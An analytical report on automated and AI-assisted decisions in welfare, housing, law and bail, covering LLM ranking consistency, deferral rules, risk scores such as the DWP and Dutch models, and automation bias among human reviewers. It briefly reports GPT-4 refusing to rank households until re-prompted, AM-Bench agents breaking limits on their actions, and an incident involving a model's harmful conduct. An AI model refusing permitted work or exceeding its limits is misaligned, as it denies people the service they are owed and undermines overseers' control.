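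For Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.13 to 0.25, depending on whether the households were single adults, families or young people. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A household could therefore move far up or down the list even though nothing about it had changed. The answers that most influenced the ranking also differed from run to run, and sometimes the influential item was a question the household had left blank.

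The models' rankings also had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Several problems weaken this as evidence against the models. Critics say the best-known of those scores is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. Among families and young people, the official scores were little better than chance at predicting who received intensive support, though who receives it also depends on what housing is available. The prompt included the fact that providers consider need and available resources, but not the policy behind the official scores, which is to put the most vulnerable first.

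An authority that does not tell a model which aim to pursue in effect leaves a policy decision to the model, because a service can defensibly favour either the household in most danger or the one with the best chance of staying housed. Pokharel and colleagues also gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with members of the public. Without predictions, the models usually gave the same answer each time they were shown a pair, but they favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, as the public had. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers prompted it again until it did.

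In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model contradicts itself within a run if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The standard measure of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of such circles and T_max is the largest number possible. Among 30 households there are 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model that produced 280 circles would score 0.75. Tossing a coin for every pair would make about a quarter of the groups circular and score about 0.09.

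A model can also rank the same cases differently from one run to the next, and this turned out to be a separate problem from contradicting itself. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on the St. Louis records and on emergency patients. Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four datasets but contradicted itself most on three of them. Llama contradicted itself least on all four. Making more comparisons produced steadier rankings but did not reduce the rate of contradictions. An agency that only ran its ranking twice and compared the lists could therefore miss the contradictions. A model with a consistent bias could also produce stable rankings without contradicting itself.

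The ranking experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the household records were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would rank the same people. GPT-5's legal results don't provide that evidence either, because ordering a housing queue, unlike deciding the car accident case, has no expected answer.

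Even the expected answer is open to dispute. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the state where both parties lived, because it also counts where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all been there, and called the shared home trivial by comparison. This judge seems to have weighed the factors rather than made an error. The judges as a group also applied the Kansas cap less often than expected, by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Some may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and used the discretion the standard gave them. Others may have misread where she lived.

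GPT-5's perfect score could therefore mean that it applied the standard well, or that it treated the standard as a rule. The difference matters wherever the law forbids officials to fetter their discretion. GPT-4o's decision in the war crimes case gives reason for caution. When Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks policy and morality should influence judgments, it discussed the realities of modern warfare but again upheld the conviction.

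### Recognising the setting

The law in force is part of the deployment context, and the car accident case shows that a model can overlook it even when the file states it plainly. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, choosing the law of the parties' home state whichever court it was meant to be sitting in. GPT-5 changed its answer when the court changed. An agency can check for this by giving a model the same case under two sets of local rules and seeing whether the result changes when it should.

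Many local rules never appear in the file. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or compiling a report. The agents ran on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each task had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. There were 20,160 runs in all.

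When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those limits fell by 73 points, which a manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have missed. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have allowed unfinished tasks to be completed but left most of the violations in place. In some versions nobody had told the agents about the limit, so the fall in compliance reflects missing information as well as poor judgement.

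A model may also need to know whether its actions have real consequences. Telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment did not affect its legal decisions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling a model its target was real did not reduce its harmful conduct. These experiments did not include other parts of the setting, such as staff workload and whether anyone will read a file before the letter goes out.

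### The argument from practical wisdom

Some scholars think that tests of this kind leave out most of what judgement is. Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, start from Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the capacity to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. They divide it into seven elements:

- not-knowing, or awareness that some of the situation remains hidden
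- emotions, which signal what is important
- sensory perception
- lived experience
- intuition, such as an experienced fisherman's sense of where to drop the line
- episteme, or theoretical knowledge
- techne, the craft knowledge that comes from making things

Koutsikouri and colleagues argue that most of the seven elements of good judgement cannot be transferred to a machine. An automated system works from known data towards a goal set by someone else, and it has no body, feelings or life to draw on. They accept that machines can use theory and written-down craft, and that pattern recognition gives them part of intuition. But they think good judgement moves continually between all seven elements, so a system with two or three still cannot judge wisely.

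The paper is conceptual and older than nearly all the models described here, so it is fair to compare its claims with how those models behave. The legal experiments fit its view of theoretical knowledge. Koutsikouri and colleagues go too far in denying that AI can relate to what it does not know, because reasoning models often detect that a fact is missing, and a plain instruction can make them more likely to stop. The claim does hold up well as a warning about what models do by default.

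People differ from each other in what they can perceive about a case as much as they differ from machines. A nurse who visits Mrs Doyle can smell burnt food and see that her husband doesn't know what day it is, but a caseworker reading the form in an office can't. Models can now take in images, but the robot experiment shows that seeing a scene does not ensure a sensible response to it.

Emotion is harder to test. GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models tended to avoid the damages cap, much as the judges did, and Posner and Saran suggest that the models may have picked up from their training texts the view that caps are unfair. If so, a system can act on a moral concern without this showing that it feels one. Emotion can also distort judgement, as in the war crimes case, where the judges sympathised with a man whose remorse had no bearing on the legal point. Koutsikouri and colleagues recognise this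 danger and say that people must attend to their feelings impartially.

These experiments did not measure lived experience or the ability to combine all seven elements. The housing rankings come closest to testing that ability, and small models did badly at them. If judgement requires lived experience by definition, no test result could count against the argument. Its defenders would then have to explain why an applicant should care how the right decision was reached.

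### The case for a model that reads everything

A caseworker who is short of time may read the form and only skim the attachments. The judges had at most an hour for each of the two cases, and three of the 31 in the war crimes experiment reached a decision that contradicted their own written reasons. GPT-4o never did so in 100 runs. A model that can take in the whole file is as likely to read the last page as the first, and it can apply a standard the same way throughout the day. An applicant whose claim depends on a sentence in a hospital letter could be better served by such a model than by a person who never reaches that sentence.

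This argument is persuasive when the decisive fact is in the file and people agree on what the standard means. It is much weaker when someone has to ask for the fact or choose between competing aims. A consistent model also repeats its mistakes, so one that is wrong about dementia would misjudge every similar household. An agency could correct the error everywhere at once, but only if it had some way of discovering it.

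### Ability, access, authority and accountability

A wrong award can result from the model's poor judgement or from its lack of access to information. If the file mentions Mr Doyle's dementia and the model still counts him as a carer, the model has judged badly. If the file does not mention it and the model has no way to contact the family, the model lacks the information it needs. A better model would help in the first case. In the second, the authority would have to let the model ask questions or see other records, which would reduce privacy.

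A model might also assess a situation perfectly but have no authority to act on its assessment, because the software accepts only the number of hours in the table. The Arkansas nurses were in that position after 2016. Managers and legislators should decide whether a model may depart from the table, and they could reasonably refuse to let even a very capable one do so until they knew how it would use that power.

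Someone must also be accountable to Mrs Doyle for the award. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept judgments from a machine they cannot influence through appointments or other means. A model's written reasons are a poor substitute for accountability, since GPT-4o could justify the same verdict in the language of either legal philosophy. The judges' reasons were also incomplete, as none mentioned sympathy, but a higher court can overrule a judge and a government can decline to promote one. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might settle low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges. An agency making thousands of such decisions a week would still have to choose which ones a person reads.

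## How risk scores choose cases for human review

Agencies that decide cases in large numbers rarely have enough staff to check them all. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has this problem with Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and in the year to March 2025 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment first, but now a statistical model selects requests for staff to check. The department argues in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that it cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and add steps for honest claimants.

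The cost of human review is one reason to use risk scores to choose cases. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that a contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 existing Universal Credit claims for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. Checking an advance is probably simpler, but at that price, checking all 1.4 million advances would cost about £380 million. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error in advances at £60 million a year at most. The department also concluded in 2023–24 that it could not recruit all the reviewers it wanted.

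An agency can choose cases by predicted risk, by the model's confidence or by the value at stake, and these methods often pick different cases. Suppose a model gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being false. An agency that routes by risk would send the claim to a person. One that routes by low confidence would let the software refuse it, because 98 percent is close to certainty, and would send a person the claims with a chance near 50 percent. One that weighs risk by value would review a £5,000 claim with a 2 percent chance of being false before a £50 claim with a 40 percent chance, because the expected loss is £100 on the first and £20 on the second.

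### The deferral rule

A simple rule combines these considerations. The agency should send a case to a person when

p_S × L > p_H × L + c

where p_S is the chance that the system decides the case wrongly, p_H is the chance that a person would, L is the cost of a wrong decision and c is the cost of the review. The system's expected error cost is on the left, and the person's expected error cost plus the cost of review is on the right.

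Suppose a review costs £30 and caseworkers get 4 percent of cases wrong. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, the agency should review every case in which the system's chance of error is above 7 percent. If a wrong decision costs £10,000, the threshold drops to 4.3 percent. If caseworkers are no more accurate than the system on some type of case, reviewing that type is never worth the cost, however much is at stake. An agency with a fixed number of staff can rank cases by the net benefit per hour of review, and review them in that order until the staff hours run out.

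The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. The burden of a review should include the applicant's delay and the trouble of finding documents, and the damage from an error should include harm to the applicant as well as money the agency loses. Mrs Doyle's award of four hours instead of ten saves her local authority money, so a rule that counted only losses to the budget would never select her file for review.

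Someone also has to estimate how likely the system and the person each are to make a mistake. In learned deferral, developers train a model to do this using past cases that include the case record, a person's decision and the correct outcome. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described a version in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). During training, the system can decide a case or pass it to a person. It is penalised for its own mistakes when it decides and for the person's mistakes when it passes the case on. Developers can add a penalty for the person's time. Over many cases, the system learns to pass on those that people handle better.

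A system that learns which cases to refer to humans can partly make up for missing context. If caseworkers who phoned applicants made much better decisions than the system about couples over 75, the system could learn to refer such couples to them, even though the form has no field for dementia. However, the developers would need reliable data on outcomes and human decisions for a broad range of cases, including ones that looked routine, and few agencies collect this.

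### Missing facts and the same incomplete record

The system calculates its confidence from the same answers as its decision, so the deferral rule cannot separate people whose records are identical. In the earlier home-care example, 10 of the 100 people need 30 hours and the other 90 need 10 hours. A good model could correctly estimate a 10 percent chance that an award of 10 hours is wrong, and the rule would then send either all 100 files to a caseworker or none. If nobody had discovered these errors, the training data would list the awards as correct and the model would estimate almost no chance of error.

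In a larger invented example, an agency makes 100,000 decisions, and 2,000 of them are wrong because of an unrecorded circumstance unrelated to the risk score. About 2 percent of the highest-scoring cases therefore contain this kind of error. Reviewing the 5,000 highest-scoring cases would cover about 100 of the 2,000 errors, as would reviewing a random sample of the same size.

Suppose the agency instead asks people to say if the form missed something important. Half of the 2,000 affected people do so, and so do 5 percent of the other 98,000, some by mistake and some in the hope of a better award. That makes 1,000 + 4,900 = 5,900 reviews, of which 1,000, or about 17 percent, concern a real error, compared with 2 percent before. Even if the agency could carry out only 5,000 reviews and chose them at random from the flagged cases, it would cover about 850 errors.

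Half is an optimistic figure, but flags work better than the score in this example whenever affected people are more likely than others to raise one. If only one in ten affected people raised a flag, 5,100 reviews would still reach 200 errors. The method would do worse than a random draw if affected people were less likely than others to respond, which could easily happen where the missing fact is an illness that makes letters hard to deal with.

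The example also assumes that the circumstance is unrelated to the score. If dementia is more common in households that score highly for some other reason, the score will send more than 100 of the errors to review. It will send fewer if households affected by dementia tend to have tidy, consistent forms, as Mrs Doyle's did.

### Selective labels and retraining

A risk score is hard to improve because the agency lacks outcomes for the cases it never examined. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In their example, a court can observe whether a defendant absconds on bail only if the judge grants bail.

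Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims from a northern district and 10,000 from a southern one, and 5 percent are false in both. It checks 1,000 northern claims at random and finds 50 false ones, then checks 200 southern claims and finds 10. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as honest, the recorded rate of false claims will be 0.5 percent in the north and 0.1 percent in the south. A model trained on this data will rate northern claims as five times as risky. If the agency then sends all its checks north, it will find about 60 false claims there and none in the south, and the next round of training will appear to confirm the model.

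Training only on the claims that staff checked would fix the problem in this example, because staff chose claims at random within each district and the rate among those checked is 5 percent in both. If northern officers had followed tip-offs, they would have found a higher rate, and a model with no record of the tip-offs would have linked it to living in the north. A model retrained mainly on its own high-scoring cases also gets little evidence about mistakes among the low-scoring ones.

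Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same loop in policing, where extra patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more recorded crime there, even if its actual crime level is average. Labels can also be wrong for cases that someone examined, because the label is often a person's decision. In the 1980s, a UK medical school trained a program on its past admissions files, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and applicants with an immigrant background.

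The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit is the best-known case of such a loop in welfare. It scored families for fraud risk so that officials could choose whom to check, and it adapted as new results came in. According to Amnesty International, this "self-learning mechanism" reproduced existing bias without meaningful human oversight, and the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. It is hard to tell how much of this came from retraining, because the model also used nationality directly as a risk indicator. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, partly for this use of nationality. The tax authority no longer uses the model.

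The journalist Heikkilä puts the number of victims of the wider scandal in the tens of thousands. Many families lost jobs, homes or marriages because of the debts. The risk score only selected families for checks and would not have had these effects on its own. Officials then demanded back large sums, in some cases whole years of benefit over small mistakes. The harm from a wrong referral depends on what the agency does next, and a deferral rule that includes only a few pounds of staff time can badly understate it.

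### Universal Credit advances in the UK

The British model was a response to fraud. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that auditors found 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first 18 months after the department allowed online requests. The department has used the model alongside other controls since May 2022.

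The model is a classifier trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. It estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, the system pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model made the referral. The system also sends caseworkers a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk. This discourages them from assuming that every referral is suspicious, and it gives the department outcomes for cases the model would have let through, which is the standard remedy for selective labels.

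The Department for Work and Pensions reports that caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a control sample, which it says combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This probably means that the department took the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembles all requests. If half the sample were high-risk, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, and the ratio could not exceed 2. If so, the share of recognisable fraud that the model sends to caseworkers is 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. For example, if it referred 5 percent of requests, caseworkers would see about 14.5 percent of that fraud, and the rest would go through unless another control stopped it. The actual share of requests referred is unknown because the department withholds the scale of use in its December 2025 transparency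 record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

The measured savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The department cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis. Schofield plausibly credits the full set of controls with preventing much more fraud, but also says the department has no formal random programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. It has to infer the total from wider statistics, so its estimate ranges from nothing to £60 million. The control sample can show that the model beats chance, but the department does not appear to use it to measure how much fraud remains.

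Honest claimants pay for the model in other ways. Half of those whom it refers and staff then approve get their money at least a day later than people paid automatically, and they may have to find extra documents. This burden does not fall evenly. For some groups, the department published how likely the model was to refer a request, and how likely a caseworker was to reject it after referral, each relative to a comparison group:

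| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance of rejection after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By that test, the model works well for couples and people with an illness, but not for older claimants or non-UK nationals. The test overrates the model's performance for couples. Caseworkers were only a quarter as likely to reject a referred couple as a referred single person, which suggests that the model refers too many couples, even though it refers them slightly less often than single people. The test may underrate the model's performance for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were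 about as accurate as those of UK nationals. Still, non-UK nationals' requests were more than twice as likely to go to a caseworker who then approved them.

Leaving nationality out of the model did not prevent this difference. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry in August 2026 after confidential briefings. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department satisfied it that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor and that the safeguards work. But other facts on a claim can be more common among foreign nationals and raise their scores. For most protected characteristics, including race and disability, the department had too little data to check for disparities.

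Retraining could reduce these problems or make them worse. The department counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses payment, and feeds the outcomes back into the model. An honest claimant who could not produce a document might then enter the training data as a fraud. In July 2025 the department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the model was still in use. In July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to MPs about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

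In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said in October that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with a model that sends requests to caseworkers to check, though a claimant waiting for money may not notice the difference. In November the department was also testing a model to select existing claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme of checks on whether people are receiving the right amount, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff would still make the decisions. Until now, the programme has mainly used rules to choose claims, and in 2024–25 reviewers found 20 percent of those they checked incorrect, compared with the 24 percent the department had expected, as the National Audit Office reported.

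### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed its own model with the Dutch scandal in mind. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* reports that the city wanted a more efficient welfare system without secrecy or a hunt for supposed fraudsters. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, hoped the model would also remove bias, according to the Pulitzer Center.

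The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, at overheid.nl, it used 15 data points and the city trained it on historical data. An employee checked the applications it flagged. In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the technology commentator Mark identifies it as an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each one counted.

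The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents people on social assistance. Its members objected to the use of personal data and identified variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before the pilot began in 2023. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on the measures the city had chosen, but the city council shared the Participatieraad's concerns and ended the project. The register now lists Smart Check as archived.

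Mark gives a less favourable account, in which the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and the bias changed direction after the developers reweighted the training data. Both accounts may be true, since a model can do well on average while wrongly flagging one group more often. Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training, but it cannot provide outcomes for applications that nobody investigated. Amsterdam at least looked for bias, whereas Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

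### Random samples, staff and the people affected

Random selection finds few errors per review, as the example of 100,000 decisions shows, but it includes cases that no score or complaint would pick out. Targeted Case Review includes some randomly chosen claims so that the department can notice new types of error. The department also uses random sampling to estimate errors across most of its benefits. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), these samples suggest that about a tenth of people on Personal Independence Payment and a fifth of those on Disability Living Allowance, both disability benefits, receive less than they could. They receive less because they had not told the department that they needed more help or that their condition had worsened. A fraud score is not designed to find these people.

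Frontline staff can refer cases because of something they notice, like the nurse who smells burnt food in Mrs Doyle's kitchen. Caetano and colleagues point out that organisations routinely rely on this kind of common sense as a control, and lose it when they replace staff with software. Nobody from the authority met Mrs Doyle, so nobody could refer her. Staff also have prejudices and favourites, which a model can learn if it is trained on their referrals, so an agency should record why each case came up for review.

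Flags from applicants are the most direct way to find missing facts that harm them. They are of little use for finding fraud or overly generous awards, because fraudsters won't report themselves and few other people will volunteer that an award is too high. A risk score or a random sample is more useful for these errors. An agency that cares about both errors that harm applicants and errors that favour them therefore has to divide its reviewers' time between applicants' flags and these other methods, even if its risk score detects fraud well.

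People also need to know which fact matters. Mrs Doyle's letter said she had been awarded four hours, but not that the software had counted her husband as a carer. Her daughter might have thought the authority was short of money. If the letter had said "We have assumed that your husband can help you wash, dress and cook", her daughter would have known what to tell the authority.

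## What human reviewers add and what they miss

Suppose Mrs Doyle's file does reach a caseworker, perhaps because her daughter objected to the award. To correct it, the caseworker has to find out that Mr Doyle has dementia, judge how much care his wife needs, notice that four hours is too little, and change the award. If the caseworker fails at any of these steps, Mrs Doyle still gets four hours. If caseworkers completed each step in 80 percent of the cases that reached it, they would correct only about 41 percent of such awards (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41).

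Automation bias mainly interferes with forming a view and noticing a conflict. Green says it produces omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an omission error by skimming Mrs Doyle's file because the software didn't flag it, and a commission error by signing off four hours despite hearing about the dementia. Reviewers can also fail without bias, because they never get the missing fact or aren't free to use it.

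### What the arrangement lets a reviewer do

The way an organisation connects people to its software limits what they can contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, a person can only let the software finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the software does its work and then leaves one real choice to a person, whose answer becomes the result.
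- In involved interaction, the software and the person pass the case back and forth, and the person's answers affect what the software does next.

A route planner could give a driver one route to accept or reject, a list of routes to choose from, or a series of questions about where to go, when to leave and how often to stop. In home care, a caseworker is a trivial monitor if they can only hold back the letter. A caseworker who sets the hours after seeing the points total performs an endpoint action. With involved interaction, the caseworker might tell the software early on whether the other adult can help with washing, and the software would use that answer to calculate the points.

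Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the most potential, partly because a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but could not choose from a list of the million or so possible combinations of answers. But responsibility is harder to assign when a result comes from many exchanges. A simple stop button is also useful, since people can sometimes recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one.

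The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair. An authority could believe it had met all four and still leave Mrs Doyle with four hours, if it took "information" to mean only the form, the points and the rule. Her caseworker would understand how the software reached its result but have no reason to doubt it.

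### Bail judges who override an algorithm

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved these decisions by overriding the algorithm. By law, the judges could consider only facts relevant to the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. This narrow aim lets researchers score the overrides.

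The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the two agree on 70 of these releases, each also releases ten people whom the other would detain. If five of the judge's ten miss court or reoffend, and only three of the algorithm's ten would have done so, the judge's overrides have added two cases of misconduct.

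The judge detained the ten defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' cases. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so more lenient judges had received similar defendants and released them.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

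The better judges were similar to the weaker ones in demographics, politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants whose recorded details were similar. The main difference seems to be how they used facts the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so the unrecorded facts they used probably helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that the other things they considered made their decisions worse.

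The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey about when they set cash bail, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

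These results mostly support Meehl's warning that people find too many exceptions, but they also show that some people can tell a real exception, like Meehl's broken leg, from a distraction. An agency would struggle to identify these people when hiring, because experience did not distinguish them. Counting overrides would not identify them either, so the agency would have to track the outcomes of each reviewer's decisions.

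The study's measure also suits bail better than many other decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young offenders lighter sentences than their high risk scores implied. This might count as poor judgement in a test based only on reoffending, but a judge may reasonably see youth as grounds for leniency.

### The facts that magistrates write down

Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, give written reasons for their bail decisions, which show some of the unrecorded facts they use. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* analysed 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, the researchers found all the simple decision trees that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. About 18 percent of decisions contradicted every one of these trees, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2 to 33 percent.

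The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplained decisions. They traced all 100 to errors on the form, facts from outside the county, or case details missing from the database. One defendant had a missed court date on file but told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere that day. Two others faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but one attack was much more violent, and only the less violent attacker was granted release without having to pay bail.

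The paper treats these decisions as noise and removes them before testing how well a simple rule describes each magistrate. For 17 of the 21, a small decision tree matches at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. But if 18 percent have been removed, 85 percent of the rest is only about 70 percent of the total. Some of the removed decisions are also the best argument for involving a person, because the magistrate learned something that the database could not have supplied.

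This flexibility also meant that defendants were treated less consistently. A magistrate reached the same result on similar cases 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time. The cases were similar on the record, so unrecorded facts could explain some of the disagreement. But those facts would lower both figures, so the 21-point gap probably reflects differences between the magistrates. The study did not test which decisions were right.

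### Child welfare and college admissions

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from child welfare. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a hotline using Allegheny County's risk score. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that the county's staff also narrowed the gap in how often calls about Black and white children led to an investigation, from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent.

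Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective US university to test how much a score sways professionals. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but placed 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, alongside the rest of the application.

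The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised these applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The officers had plenty of other evidence, including recommendation letters that were not among the models' inputs. The university also presented the score as a rough guide for directing attention and never used it as a cut-off.

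This result is only partly reassuring, because the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so a lucky score could have raised someone's chances by a quarter without the study detecting it. In most cases the two scores also differed by only one or two tenths, so we can't tell whether officers ignored the scores altogether or used them but disregarded small differences. The result is evidence against the idea that professionals automatically follow whatever number is on the screen. The experiment didn't test whether they would spot a badly wrong score, because neither model was known to be worse than the other.

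### Noticing wrong advice

Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how well US high school students had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, along with an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the estimate, and 184 could adjust it.

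People who could adjust the estimates made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to change an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did change one with a large error, they changed it by less. They were still more confident in their predictions than people who could not adjust the estimates (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale).

People intervened least where they were needed most, perhaps because they had the same nine facts as the model. A sensible estimate is most wrong for a student whose result differs most from what the profile suggests, such as one with every advantage who did badly. A person reading the same profile would also expect a good result, and so would see nothing wrong with the estimate. In a separate summary of the work, Sele and Chugunova say that the effect of human involvement probably depends on the reliability of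 the system, the expertise of the reviewer and the reviewer's access to the inputs.

Expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will catch a system's errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research on police in London, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

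More information about the case can help reviewers. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information. More information about the algorithm helps less reliably. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS describes, wrong recommendations for antidepressants did the most damage when they came with short, easily understood explanations. But other research has found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right.

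Automation bias is harder to detect in services that are already running. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. The low rate of disagreement does not by itself show that officials are rubber-stamping the ratings, because if the system rates most inmates as low-risk and most of those do not reoffend, agreeing with it will usually be right. A better measure of automation bias would be how often officials agree with the system when its rating is wrong.

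### Acting on a disagreement

Working conditions can make it difficult for reviewers to correct the errors they notice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change a person's group. According to the EDPS, however, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

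Managers can also give reviewers the wrong goal. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. Many therefore sent notices without a proper review. These employees may have understood that averaging a year's income could create a false debt.

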